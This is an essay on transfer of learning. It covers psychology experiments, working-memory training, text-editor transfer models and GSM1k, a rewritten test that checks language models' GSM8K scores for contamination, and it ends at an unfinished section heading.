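Even when two tasks clearly share a principle, people may fail to use it. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes a 1980 experiment in which Gick and Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The participants had first memorised three stories, including one about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. When the experimenters hinted that an earlier story might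 help, 92 percent found the solution. Without the hint, only 20 percent did, compared with about 10 percent of people who had no such story.

Both groups had memorised the general's solution, so the difference was whether they noticed that it applied. In later work, Gick and Holyoak found that 66 percent of people solved the problem when given the principle alone, compared with nearly 80 percent when given example stories. Judd was probably right that principles help, but overlap between what someone has learned and what a test requires does not guarantee transfer.

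### Nine dimensions of distance

Researchers have also disagreed about far transfer because they use the term for very different things. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) proposed nine dimensions for describing how far apart the learning and the test are. Three concern what carries over and six the circumstances. Judd's experiment fits them roughly as follows.

| Dimension | Question | Judd's experiment |
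|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Is it a fixed procedure or a general principle? | A general principle |
| Performance change | Does speed, accuracy or approach improve? | Accuracy |
| Memory demands | Must people recall the skill and see that it applies? | Probably low, since the explanation concerned the task |
| Knowledge domain | Is the subject matter the same? | The same |
| Physical context | Is the place the same? | Apparently the same |
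| Temporal context | How much time has passed? | Not reported, probably little |
| Functional context | Is the purpose the same? | The same, hitting a target |
| Social context | Do people work alone or together? | Not reported |
| Modality | Is the form of the activity the same? | Different for the explanation, which was in words |

Judd's boys used a general principle, but in a situation very close to the one where they had learned it. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a principle from a school lesson to help someone years later in a different subject.

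Barnett and Ceci thought it was misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, because the studies differ along so many dimensions that combining them means comparing "apples and oranges". Even if each of the nine dimensions had only two settings, near and far, there would be 512 possible combinations. They judged the evidence for transfer substantial under some conditions, but said that researchers had never tested many of the most important ones.

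Their scheme has no rule for weighing a year's delay against a change of subject, so a believer in far transfer can always blame a failed experiment on one dimension or another. An average is less misleading when the studies are similar. In research on memory training, most tests of far transfer are reasoning tests that people take in a laboratory soon after training, so it makes more sense to combine the results.

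### A memory exercise and a reasoning test

People have long hoped to improve memory in general by exercising it. In 1911 Sleight reported on 84 schoolgirls in four groups. Three groups spent 12 hours over six weeks memorising poetry, arithmetical tables or the gist of prose passages, and the fourth had no training. All the girls took ten memory tests at the beginning, middle and end. Practice with the tests raised scores by an average of 52 points, but the trained groups finished only 5 to 10 points ahead of the untrained one. Without the untrained group, one could easily have credited the training with most of the improvement.

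The modern studies concern working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People who do well on tests of working memory also tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. If greater working memory capacity makes people reason better, training that increases it should raise their reasoning scores.

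In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues tested this with an exercise called the dual n-back. Every three seconds, the participant hears a letter and sees a square somewhere on a screen, then decides whether the letter or the square's position matches the one from n steps earlier. The program increases n when the participant does well. Different groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, about 25 minutes a day, while control groups took the reasoning tests without training. In these tests, people chose the piece that completed a pattern of shapes.

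The trained groups improved more on the reasoning tests, and the difference grew with the amount of training. Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that fluid intelligence can improve without practice on the tests. If so, the training had improved performance on a task that looked almost nothing like the exercise, although a follower of Thorndike could have called working memory the shared element.

Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013), in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, found serious problems with the 2008 paper, which had combined four small studies, some with as few as seven or eight people in a group. The people who trained for eight days took a different reasoning test from everyone else. Those who trained for 19 days had 20 minutes for their test, while those who trained for 12 or 17 days had only 10. These differences between the tests could explain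 some or all of the apparent benefit of longer training. Taken separately, only two of the four studies showed transfer to reasoning.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Redick and colleagues ran their own experiment with 73 young adults. Twenty-four completed 20 sessions of the dual n-back, 29 completed 20 sessions of visual search, and the other 20 had no training. In the visual search task, people looked for a letter F among similar letters. Like the dual n-back, it became harder as people improved, but earlier research on more than 500 people had found that skill at such search tasks is unrelated to working memory capacity. Everyone took 17 tests, including eight of fluid intelligence, at the start, middle and end.

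Both trained groups got better at what they had practised, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any of the 17 tests. Three of the reasoning tests had only five or six questions and were too easy to show much improvement, but leaving them out did not change the result.

Many participants nevertheless thought the memory exercise had helped them. Ten of the 23 dual n-back trainees who answered the question said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with five of the other 49 people. One reported better short-term memory. Self-reports are therefore poor evidence that this kind of training works.

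The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Researchers usually express the benefit of training as an effect size, which is the trained group's extra gain divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. IQ scales have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect size of 0.4 equals 6 points of IQ. With groups of 24 and 20 people, chance would typically shift the result by about 0.3. Redick and colleagues had a good chance of finding an effect of 0.8, but little chance of finding one of 0.1 or 0.2.

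Adrian Owen and colleagues had already run a far larger online study, *Putting Brain Training to the Test* (2010), with 11,430 participants. For six weeks, some practised reasoning and planning tasks, some practised a wider mix that included memory and attention, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. Participants improved at every task they practised, but the study found no transfer to other tests, even closely related ones. With so many participants, it is unlikely to have missed a useful effect by chance. A better objection is that participants practised too little, since the study required only ten minutes a day, three times a week. That objection does not apply to Redick's participants, who trained for at least ten hours. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, another laboratory's repetition of the dual n-back experiment, also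 found no gain in reasoning.

Some narrower findings fit Thorndike's theory well. Redick's dual n-back group did not improve even on two other tests of working memory, in which people remembered lists of letters or positions. Redick and colleagues noted that scores on such tests are only weakly related to scores on n-back tasks, so the two may share few mental processes. But in *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues trained people on tasks that combine remembering a list with other mental work, and the trainees improved on similar tasks with different materials.

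*Executive Function and Transfer Effect Training in Children* (2025), a pilot study, tested the idea more directly by adding a task to the training. Children who practised an n-back task improved on other tests of updating what they held in memory. Those who also practised ignoring distracting arrows improved on tests of inhibition as well. Neither group improved in fluid intelligence or task switching.

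These results also show why a correlation between two tests doesn't reliably predict transfer. According to Redick and colleagues, working memory capacity and fluid intelligence share about half their variance, so differences in one statistically account for about half the differences in the other. Training could improve memory through the half unrelated to reasoning. The shared half may also reflect a common cause that practice doesn't change.

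### Control groups and combined results

A passive control group takes the tests but is given nothing to do in between. An active control group spends the same time on another demanding activity that should not improve the ability under study. The difference matters because people who train for weeks may try harder on the final test or expect to do better, and these effects look like benefits of the training when the comparison is with a passive group.

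Redick and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Melby-Lervåg and Hulme (2013) that combined 22 comparisons from earlier studies. The average effect of working-memory training on tests of nonverbal ability was 0.19 standard deviations. It was 0.38, or almost 6 IQ points, in the 12 comparisons with an untreated control group, and 0.00 in the 10 with a treated control group.

The two sets of studies may have differed in other ways, so the control groups may not account for the whole gap. In Redick's experiment the type of control group made no difference, since the dual n-back trainees did not outperform even the untrained group. An active control group can also hide a real benefit if its activity happens to improve the ability being tested. Redick and colleagues included both types for this reason. If both trained groups had outperformed the untrained one by the same amount, either expectation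 or some benefit common to both activities could have caused it.

In AI research, the original model serves as a passive control, and a copy trained on unrelated material serves as an active one. A model has no expectations, but almost any further training can change how it formats its answers, which can raise its score without improving the skill.

More recent meta-analyses separate the tests by how much they resemble the training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies. *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024) combined 52 comparisons, covering 3,737 people in total, and left out tests very similar to the trained task. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (2026) covers people with mild cognitive impairment, and its figure for tests unlike the training comes from five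 trials that retested people well after training ended.

| Meta-analysis | Tests much like the training | Other memory tests | Distant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melby-Lervåg and Hulme | – | 0.79 verbal, 0.52 spatial | 0.19 |
| The 87 studies | about 0.8 | about 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| *Can we enhance working memory?* | – | 0.18 | – |
| *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* | – | – | 0.02 |

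In the 87 studies, the benefit falls from the equivalent of about 12 IQ points on tests much like the training to less than 1.5 points on distant ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the older adults runs from −0.26 to 0.29, so those five trials can't exclude a modest benefit or a modest harm. In *Can we enhance working memory?*, the small benefit on other memory tests was about the same with active and passive control groups, which makes expectation a less likely explanation.

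*Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (2024) combined six meta-analyses and found a small but statistically significant gain in working memory. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024) reviews similar work by Sala and colleagues and concludes that the psychological literature does not support claims of far transfer from cognitive training.

### The ACTIVE trial

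The best evidence for a distant benefit comes from ACTIVE, a US trial that tested whether cognitive training helps older people stay independent. *Overview of the ACTIVE Study at 20 Years* (Willis and Rebok, 2019) reports that the trial enrolled 2,802 people aged 65 to 94. The researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to an untrained control group. The trained groups attended ten sessions over about six weeks, and some people in each group had a few booster sessions later. In the speed training, participants practised picking out visual information quickly on a screen, and the exercise adapted to their performance.

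On cognitive tests, each group improved mostly in the ability it had trained. According to *Alzheimer's disease prevention*, the groups trained in reasoning and speed still performed better in those abilities after ten years. All three trained groups also showed less decline in everyday activities. But these last results relied largely on people's own reports, and the control group had received no attention from trainers, so expectation may have contributed.

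Expectation is less likely to explain the dementia results. *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* reports that people in the speed group developed dementia at a 29 percent lower rate than the control group over ten years (hazard ratio 0.71, 95 percent confidence interval 0.50 to 0.998). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the result only just reached statistical significance. If none of the three kinds of training had any effect, there would still be about a one in seven chance that at least one would reach that threshold.

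A 20-year follow-up using Medicare records, published in 2026, strengthened the case. It found about 25 percent fewer dementia diagnoses among people who had speed training with booster sessions, but no clear benefit from speed training without boosters or from the other two kinds of training.

A diagnosis many years later is far from a computer exercise in time, place and purpose. But the trial measured how many people developed a disease, and training might affect that without giving anyone a skill they could apply to new problems. If the speed group had gained a general ability, its members should also have done better on the memory and reasoning tests. Gross, Rebok and Boot, three of the researchers involved in the later work, acknowledge in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (2019) that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday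 functioning.

### Detterman's case and a reply

The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued in 1993 that far transfer is rare in general, not just in memory training. He defined transfer as "the degree to which a behavior will be repeated in a new situation". In a passage that Bransford and Schwartz quote, he argued that most studies fail to find it and that the rest find it only by using generous criteria. He saw nothing in these studies to contradict Thorndike's view that transfer depends on how similar two situations are. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, 20 percent solved the problem without a hint and 92 percent solved it after one, so whether transfer seems rare or common depends on whether solutions that needed a hint are counted.

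Bransford and Schwartz reply that the usual tests measure the wrong thing. The experimenter isolates people from books, colleagues and feedback, then checks whether they can apply earlier learning directly. Outside the laboratory, people can look things up and try again, so education may be useful mainly because it prepares them to learn.

As an example, they describe asking fifth graders and college students to write a plan for saving bald eagles from extinction, a topic none of them had studied. Both groups wrote poor plans. But when the researchers asked what the students would want to find out first, the fifth graders mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat. The college students asked about ecosystems, predators and which specialists a recovery plan would need. A conventional transfer test would have missed this difference.

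The example is suggestive, but it is not strong evidence of transfer from schooling. The college students were years older and had done well enough at school to reach college, and either difference might explain their better questions. The comparison also covered only the questions. A better test would give a trained group and a control group the same new material and compare how quickly they learn it, which would measure the "ability to improve" that Thorndike and Woodworth admitted they had left out. Still, the reply cannot support the original claim for memory training, that people would score higher on reasoning tests as soon as they finished the exercise.

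## Text editors: predicting transfer by counting shared rules

The most serious objection to the identical-elements theory is still that it is circular. In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly named the shared elements after seeing the results. If Be. had not improved at judging circles, for example, Thorndike and Woodworth could have said that circles and rectangles have too little in common.

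The National Academies add that naming the elements in advance is harder than it sounds. Some tasks that seem similar produce little transfer, and some that seem unrelated produce a lot. A convincing test needs a list of each task's elements made without using the transfer scores, and a way to predict the amount of transfer from the overlap between the lists. In the 1980s the psychologists Mark Singley and John Anderson produced both for three text-editing programs.

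### Rules as elements

Singley and Anderson thought Thorndike had been too vague about what an element is and when two elements are identical. As their element they chose the production rule, an instruction of the form "if this condition holds, do this". One rule for the editor Emacs might be "if the next edit is to delete a line, and the cursor is on that line, press control-K". The condition can include a goal or a memory as well as something on the screen. Anderson (1993) presents the production rule as an improvement on the behaviourists' bond between stimulus and response.

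A rule also works in only one direction, because it is knowledge of how to do a particular thing. The National Academies describe experiments in which people practised working out the results of functions in the programming language LISP. They got better at working out the results of other functions but not at writing functions, and people who practised writing functions showed the opposite pattern. A rule-based theory can explain why only the practised skill improved, because reading a function and writing one use different rules. If the elements were facts about LISP, both skills should have improved.

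Singley and Anderson wrote 107 rules that could simulate editing in all three programs. The programs shared some of these rules, especially those for planning an edit, and differed most in the keystrokes. They based the rules on Card, Moran and Newell's 1983 analysis of text editing, so the rules did not depend on how much transfer the learners showed.

Singley and Anderson predicted transfer by calculating the percentage of rules that two editors shared, giving more weight to the rules people used more often. For example, if editing a page in a new program takes four rules and the learner already knows two of them from an old program, the overlap is 50% before weighting.

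| Rule | Uses per page | Already known? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the next marked edit | 6 | Yes |
| Work out what kind of edit it is | 6 | Yes |
| Press the key that moves down a line | 15 | No |
| Press the key that deletes a line | 3 | No |

The learner knows half of the rules, but those rules account for only 12 of the 30 uses, so the predicted transfer is 40 percent. Weighting rules by how often they are used makes sense because a learner who doesn't know how to move down a line will be held up 15 times on every page.

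### Three editors in six days

Taatgen's *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013) describes in detail the experiment, which Singley and Anderson published in 1985. The learners were students at a secretarial school who typed well but had never used a text editor. They worked three hours a day from printed pages of 18 lines, each page with six marked edits. Two of the programs, ED and EDT, were line editors, an older kind that shows one line at a time and changes it through typed commands. In ED, for example, the command s/is/was/p replaces "is" with "was". Emacs is a screen editor, which displays part of the text and lets the user move a cursor around it.

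One group used Emacs on all six days. Two groups used a single line editor for four days, while two others switched from one line editor to the other after two days. These four groups then used Emacs for the last two days.

Singley and Anderson measured transfer as

percent transfer = 100 × (A − B) / (A − C)

where A is the time per edit for beginners on their first day with an editor. B is the time for people who are new to that editor but have practised another, and C is the time for people who have practised the same editor all along. With ED, beginners needed 115 seconds per edit. People who had spent two days on EDT needed 46 seconds when they first used ED, and people who had spent those two days on ED needed 44. Transfer was therefore 69/71, or 97 percent. The transfer ratio in the first worked example divided by the gain on the practised task, whereas this formula divides by what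 direct practice on the new task would have gained.

Singley and Anderson then used the pauses between keystrokes to separate planning from typing. Most of the learning was in planning, so they compared their predictions with the planning times for two stages of an edit, moving to the right line and changing it. The last column of the table comes from Taatgen's later model, which breaks the rules into smaller steps.

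| Stage | From | To | Observed transfer | Predicted from shared rules | Predicted from smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a line | ED | EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| Moving to a line | EDT | ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Moving to a line | ED or EDT | Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing a line | ED | EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Changing a line | EDT | ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Changing a line | ED or EDT | Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

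The rule count was good at predicting which transfers would be larger. Anyone might have guessed that two line editors would have more in common with each other than with a screen editor, but the count also put the four transfers between line editors in the right order. Its only mistake was in the order of the two transfers to Emacs, where the observed figures differ by one point.

It was much worse at predicting the amounts. All six predictions were too low, by 14 to 19 points for transfer between the line editors and by 22 and 35 points for transfer to Emacs. Averaged over the two stages, observed transfer from a line editor to Emacs was about 62 percent, compared with a predicted 33 percent. The National Academies conclude that the data strongly supported the predictions, while Taatgen concludes that the model "was clearly missing something". Both conclusions are reasonable, because the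 model predicted the order well but not the amounts.

Some of the missing transfer may have had little to do with editing rules. The formula counts everything that made people faster than beginners on their first day as transfer from the old editor, including familiarity with the marked-up pages and the routine of the experiment. The groups also practised for equal hours, so people with slower editors completed fewer edits. These problems make the exact percentages less reliable, but they don't explain why the rule count ranked the transfers so well.

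In *Transfer between text editors* (1987), other researchers report successfully using rules to predict training times for two screen editors. The editors were nearly the same, except for whether the user named the action or the text it applied to first. The predictions came from a model based on one that Polson and Kieras had described two years earlier, so this test also avoids the charge of circularity.

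Tetzlaff (1987), in *Transfer of learning*, divided the commands of one text editor into four sets and had different groups learn the sets in different orders. The groups' performance differed significantly. A simple count of shared rules can't account for differences between people who have learned the same commands, because the count is the same whatever order they learned them in.

### Breaking the rules into smaller steps

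Taatgen thought counting shared rules had underpredicted transfer by so much because the rules were too large. To delete a line, a user presses control-K in Emacs, types a period and a d in ED, and types d in EDT. If the keystroke is part of the rule, these are three different rules, and the count predicts no transfer between them. But apart from the keystroke, all three have the same steps: check that the page calls for a deletion, check that it is time to make the edit, and send the keystroke to the hands.

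Taatgen therefore split each rule into primitive elements. Each element either compares two pieces of information, such as the line the user is on and the line to edit, or copies one piece from one place in the mind to another, such as from sight to memory. Anything specific to the task, such as "control-K", is stored outside the elements and fetched when needed.

A beginner has to recall and carry out these steps one at a time. When one step repeatedly follows another, the learner gradually combines the two, and later combines the result with further steps. After enough practice, the whole sequence and its specific keystroke become a single rule that works only for that editor. The sequences built earlier contain no keystrokes, so they are still useful in other editors. Someone who has learned to delete lines in ED already has the complete general sequence for Emacs and only has to attach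 a new keystroke.

Moving to the right line is an example of why transfer to Emacs was lower. In Emacs, the user can see whether the cursor has reached the line, but in a line editor, the user has to remember the current position and update it after every move. The two line editors share all the general steps for moving to a line, while Emacs shares only two of them, a comparison and a copying step.

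The model's predictions in the table are off by 6.5 points on average, compared with about 20 for the rule count. For transfer to Emacs, the two predictions average about 62 percent, almost exactly what Singley and Anderson observed. The model ranks the four transfers between line editors slightly less accurately, although some of those differences are too small to matter much.

An arithmetic experiment by Elio (1986), which Taatgen also modelled, shows the difference between large and small elements more clearly. People memorised formulas for rating the pollution in a water sample, solved 50 problems with them, and then solved 50 more with new formulas. One group's new formulas kept the basic calculations but combined the results in a new way, a second group's kept the way of combining results but used new calculations, and a third group's changed both.

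People were faster on steps that had stayed the same, as a count of identical rules would predict. But even the third group benefited from its earlier practice. Taatgen's explanation is that all the formulas required people to read values from a screen, hold results in mind and return to the main problem after each calculation. Familiarity with the screen could also have helped.

### Transfer without surface likeness

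Tasks that look nothing alike can share small elements that have no content. Taatgen gives the example of counting from 2 to 5 and answering the question "Is a canary an animal?" To count, a person starts at 2, recalls that 3 comes next, checks whether that is the end, and continues until reaching 5. To answer the question, they can start at "canary", recall that a canary is a bird, check whether that is the target, and continue until reaching "animal". The steps for starting and continuing are the same. Only the endings differ, because the question needs a "yes" or a "no".

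In the simulation, practice at counting speeds up learning to answer such questions. This shows one way far transfer could happen, but it isn't evidence that it happens in people, who learned to do both tasks long ago. An experiment by Day and Goldstone (2011), which Taatgen cites, is more persuasive. Learning to control a ball that swung between two elastic bands helped people with a later task, stabilising a city's population, which followed the same principle.

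Gick and Holyoak's participants usually needed a hint before they applied the general's story to the tumour. In Taatgen's theory, people don't need to notice any likeness between tasks, because a sequence learned in one is available when another requires the same steps. These may be quite different kinds of transfer, since the first gives people an idea for solving an unfamiliar problem and the second helps them learn a new procedure faster.

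### Can small enough elements explain anything?

Any two activities overlap if we divide them into small enough steps. Adding up a bill and frying an egg both involve looking at something and remembering what it was. If that counted as a shared element, the theory could explain any case of transfer and would be as circular as before.

Taatgen's model has some protection against this. It starts with a fixed set of about 1,700 elements, which researchers can't add to when they model a new task. The model assumes that everyone has all of these elements from the start, so sharing single elements predicts no transfer. Transfer depends on sequences of elements that people have to learn, and there are about 1.4 million possible sequences even counting only pairs. The model also predicts how many seconds an edit takes at each stage of practice, so its errors are visible. For example, its predicted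 times are too short at first, partly because it simulates perfect memory for the instructions.

But researchers still decide which steps make up each task and where the information is held, and Taatgen admits that this leaves some "wiggle-room" to manipulate transfer. The software reorders the steps of a new task to overlap as much as possible with old ones, which takes one decision away from the researcher but also favours transfer. Taatgen also sets the speed of learning separately for each experiment, and the highest setting is ten times the lowest. He justifies this by saying that people start some tasks with more relevant skills than others, which is plausible, but nobody measured those skills independently.

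Taatgen also acknowledges that the theory "has not made any predictions yet". It has been fitted only to results that were already known, including some of the memory-training results in the previous section. Its smaller errors on the editor data are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. Singley and Anderson's count was less accurate, but it gave them less freedom to adjust the prediction.

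The theory does make testable predictions. Transfer should shrink with long practice, as people replace general sequences with rules that fit only one task. In a simulation that gave every editor the same number of edits, transfer from ED to the other editors fell as the training on ED grew longer. Taatgen cites two earlier experiments with similar results in people. The theory also predicts that practice in switching between two tasks should help much less with other tasks if each item's position on the screen shows which task to do, because people no longer have to plan ahead. A researcher could write the model for such an experiment, fix the learning speed, and publish the prediction before testing anyone.

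### Stored answers in alphabet arithmetic

The editor models assume that researchers know how people do the task. This was fairly safe for text editing because the learners received just enough instruction to complete the edits and had few other methods to choose from, although practice can change the method people use.

In the ten-letter experiment described in the first section, Logan and Klapp (1991), in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, trained people on 40 facts such as A + 2 = C. A sensible list of rules for this task would include starting at the given letter, moving forward one letter at a time, and stopping after the given number of steps. These rules are the same for every letter, so counting shared rules would have predicted a lot of transfer to new letters. Instead, most of the gain in speed disappeared when the letters changed.

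Logan's 1988 explanation was that people store a separate memory of the answer each time they solve a problem. When the problem comes up again, they use whichever produces an answer first, counting or one of the stored memories. If each memory has a one in ten chance of being faster than counting, a person with one memory will still count nine times out of ten. With 20 memories, the chance that at least one is faster is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. By the end of training, participants had seen each fact nearly 150 times, so they rarely needed to count. They had no stored answers for new letters, so they had to count again.

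This explanation need not be circular, because the practice times supported it before the letters changed. By the end of practice, participants took 45 milliseconds per step. If they had been moving through the alphabet, they would have covered 22 letters a second, faster than anyone can recite it. A researcher who saw only those times could have concluded that participants were mostly recalling answers and predicted little transfer. Most benchmark scores record only whether an AI model's answers are right, so they provide no similar evidence of recall.

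In ordinary arithmetic, by contrast, skilled adults mostly remember the answers to simple sums and products, so particular facts carry over from practice. Rickard and Bourne (1996) found complete transfer when the elements of a test problem exactly matched those of a practised one.

The National Academies contrast alphabet arithmetic with an experiment by MacKay (1982) that had almost the opposite result. People who spoke both English and German repeated a sentence 12 times, speaking as fast as they could, and got faster until each repetition took about two seconds. When they then said the sentence in the other language, they were just as fast, even though the words and mouth movements were different. MacKay explained that they already had years of practice with the sounds of both languages, so only the sentence's meaning was new, and that was the same in both.

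In alphabet arithmetic, counting stayed the same, but participants had mostly stopped doing it. Participants in the language experiment had been practising the part that stayed the same, which was the meaning. To predict transfer, a researcher therefore needs to know what people are learning at the time of the test, and comparing the two tasks may not reveal it. If Logan and Klapp had changed the letters after one session, while people were still counting, more of the benefit might have carried over. For a language model, the equivalent would be to look for the shared elements inside its network.

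### One faculty or many components

Text editing and alphabet sums are small, controlled tasks. In *Testing Theories of Transfer Using Error Rate Learning Curves*, Koedinger, Yudelson and Pavlik (2016) instead compared broad and narrow theories of transfer on eight datasets from students' ordinary use of educational software. They turned each theory into a statistical model that predicts how students' errors decline with practice.

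In the faculty model, practice improves a broad mental function that helps with all the tasks. In the component model, practice improves narrower functions and helps with a new task only if that task uses them. Suppose a student has practised adding fractions and now has to find the area of a circle. The faculty model predicts fewer errors because any practice helps, while the component model predicts fewer errors only if the two problems share a component, such as multiplying.

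The component models were better at predicting errors and at explaining why some tasks were harder and how learning transferred between them. A model with many components has more numbers to adjust, so it could match the data used to build it through flexibility alone. Koedinger and colleagues guarded against this by testing predictions on held-out data, where needless flexibility usually makes predictions worse.

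They also tried "strong" and "weak" versions of each model. A strong version uses the same mental functions to explain both how hard a task is and how learning transfers to it, while a weak version gives every task its own difficulty. The weak versions tended to be better at predicting the errors of new students but worse at predicting errors on new items. That makes sense, because knowing how hard one problem is doesn't help much in predicting errors on a problem nobody has tried.

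This is good evidence against a single faculty that improves with any kind of study, at least within the material these students were learning. It is weaker evidence about how narrow the components are, because a component could be the use of one formula or something needed in many subjects. Koedinger and colleagues suggest using the same method to look for trainable components of spatial reasoning.

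## GSM8K: new questions and equal practice on an arithmetic test

Singley and Anderson could count the rules that two text editors shared because they knew how people used the editors. Researchers who study language models can rarely make such a count, because most developers keep their training data private and a score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. Outside researchers can still change the test or the models' training, and three groups did so with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. All three tested models from 2024 or earlier, for which these questions were still challenging.

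OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021. One typical question asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The solution takes three steps: 3 × 2 = 6 pages each time, 6 × 2 = 12 pages a week, and 12 × 52 = 624 pages a year. The set has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions, all of which need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Developers are allowed to train on the training questions, so a model that has never seen a test question may still have practised on thousands of very similar ones.

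### A twin for an old test

The idea of rewriting a whole test to check old scores came from image recognition, where researchers had for years compared programs on the same photographs from a collection called ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could to build a new test set, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. The programs that did best on the old set also did best on the new one, and their lead was larger there. If their progress had come from fitting the old photographs, the lead should have shrunk.

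A twin test is therefore only as good as its match in difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took a lot of trouble over this. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K with 1,205 questions. The writers saw three GSM8K questions at a time and had to invent a new one with a set number of steps, without help from any language model. One of their questions is about Lee, who bought six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price per share would bring a profit of $24. (The answer is $44.)

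A second person solved each question without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the question if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 questions, 1,375 passed this check and a further audit. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, and larger numbers are harder for language models, so the team dropped another 170 questions to make the answers in the two sets similar in size.

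Zhang and colleagues then checked how well GSM1k matched GSM8K. They showed 19 participants sets of five questions, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them for spotting the GSM1k question. Participants succeeded in 21.83 percent of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in nine. In a second check, people solved an average of 4.07 questions from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k in 15 minutes, so the new test may be slightly easier.

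The third check used language models too old to have been trained on GSM8K, and they scored about the same on both tests. This is weak evidence, because these models could solve almost none of the questions. The largest version of GPT-2, for example, got 0.9 percent of the old questions right and 0.7 percent of the new ones.

### Which models dropped

Zhang and colleagues tested more than 60 models between April and July 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them, with differences calculated before rounding.

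| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

The largest drop was 8 points, though people still quote the 13 points given in an early draft of the paper. Almost all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new questions. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop.

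With tests of this length, chance typically moves the difference by up to about two points, so the 8-point drop is unlikely to be chance, but a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model could be. The drop also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues changed the worked examples shown before each question, Phi-2's drop shrank from 6.3 points to 3.4 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 6.2 to 2.3. One DeepSeek model's GSM8K score rose from 18.7 percent to 76.0 percent, and it went from doing 3 points better on the new test to 6 points worse. The pattern across families is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one model.

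### Memory of the test and other causes

If a model's score dropped on the new questions because it had memorised test questions, it should also be unusually likely to reproduce the text of those test questions. Zhang and colleagues measured this by running each GSM8K test question through the model and recording the probability it assigned to each next token. They added up the logarithms of these probabilities and divided by the number of characters, so that they could compare questions of different lengths and models that split text into tokens differently.

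Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to drop more in accuracy on the new questions. The paper's analysis gives the rank correlation as 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated, but its abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation. If the analysis is right, the probability a model assigned to the text accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in rank.

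Some exceptions suggest why the relationship is so loose. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but did not assign the GSM8K text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with rewards for correct solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these rewards carried information about how to solve GSM8K questions even if the questions themselves never appeared in training. The Llemma models, by contrast, showed almost no drop, even though their developers found a few GSM8K questions in the published training data.

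A score can also be inflated without any leak. A developer might save many versions of a model during training and release the one with the best GSM8K score, or collect training questions that closely resemble the benchmark's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation.

They also argue that even the models with large drops had learned to solve problems. Phi-2 lost 6.3 points but still solved half of a set of questions it could not have seen. That is close to the 54.4 percent scored by Llama-2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size. In terms of the first worked example, most of Phi-2's score carried over to new items.

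Zhang and colleagues' argument about the leading models is less certain. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company removed test questions from the training data of just one model. They therefore suspect that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. This is plausible, but it also means that a twin test is poor at detecting contamination in strong models, because a model that can solve 93 percent of the questions unaided can gain at most 7 points by remembering answers.

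### Fifty versions of each question

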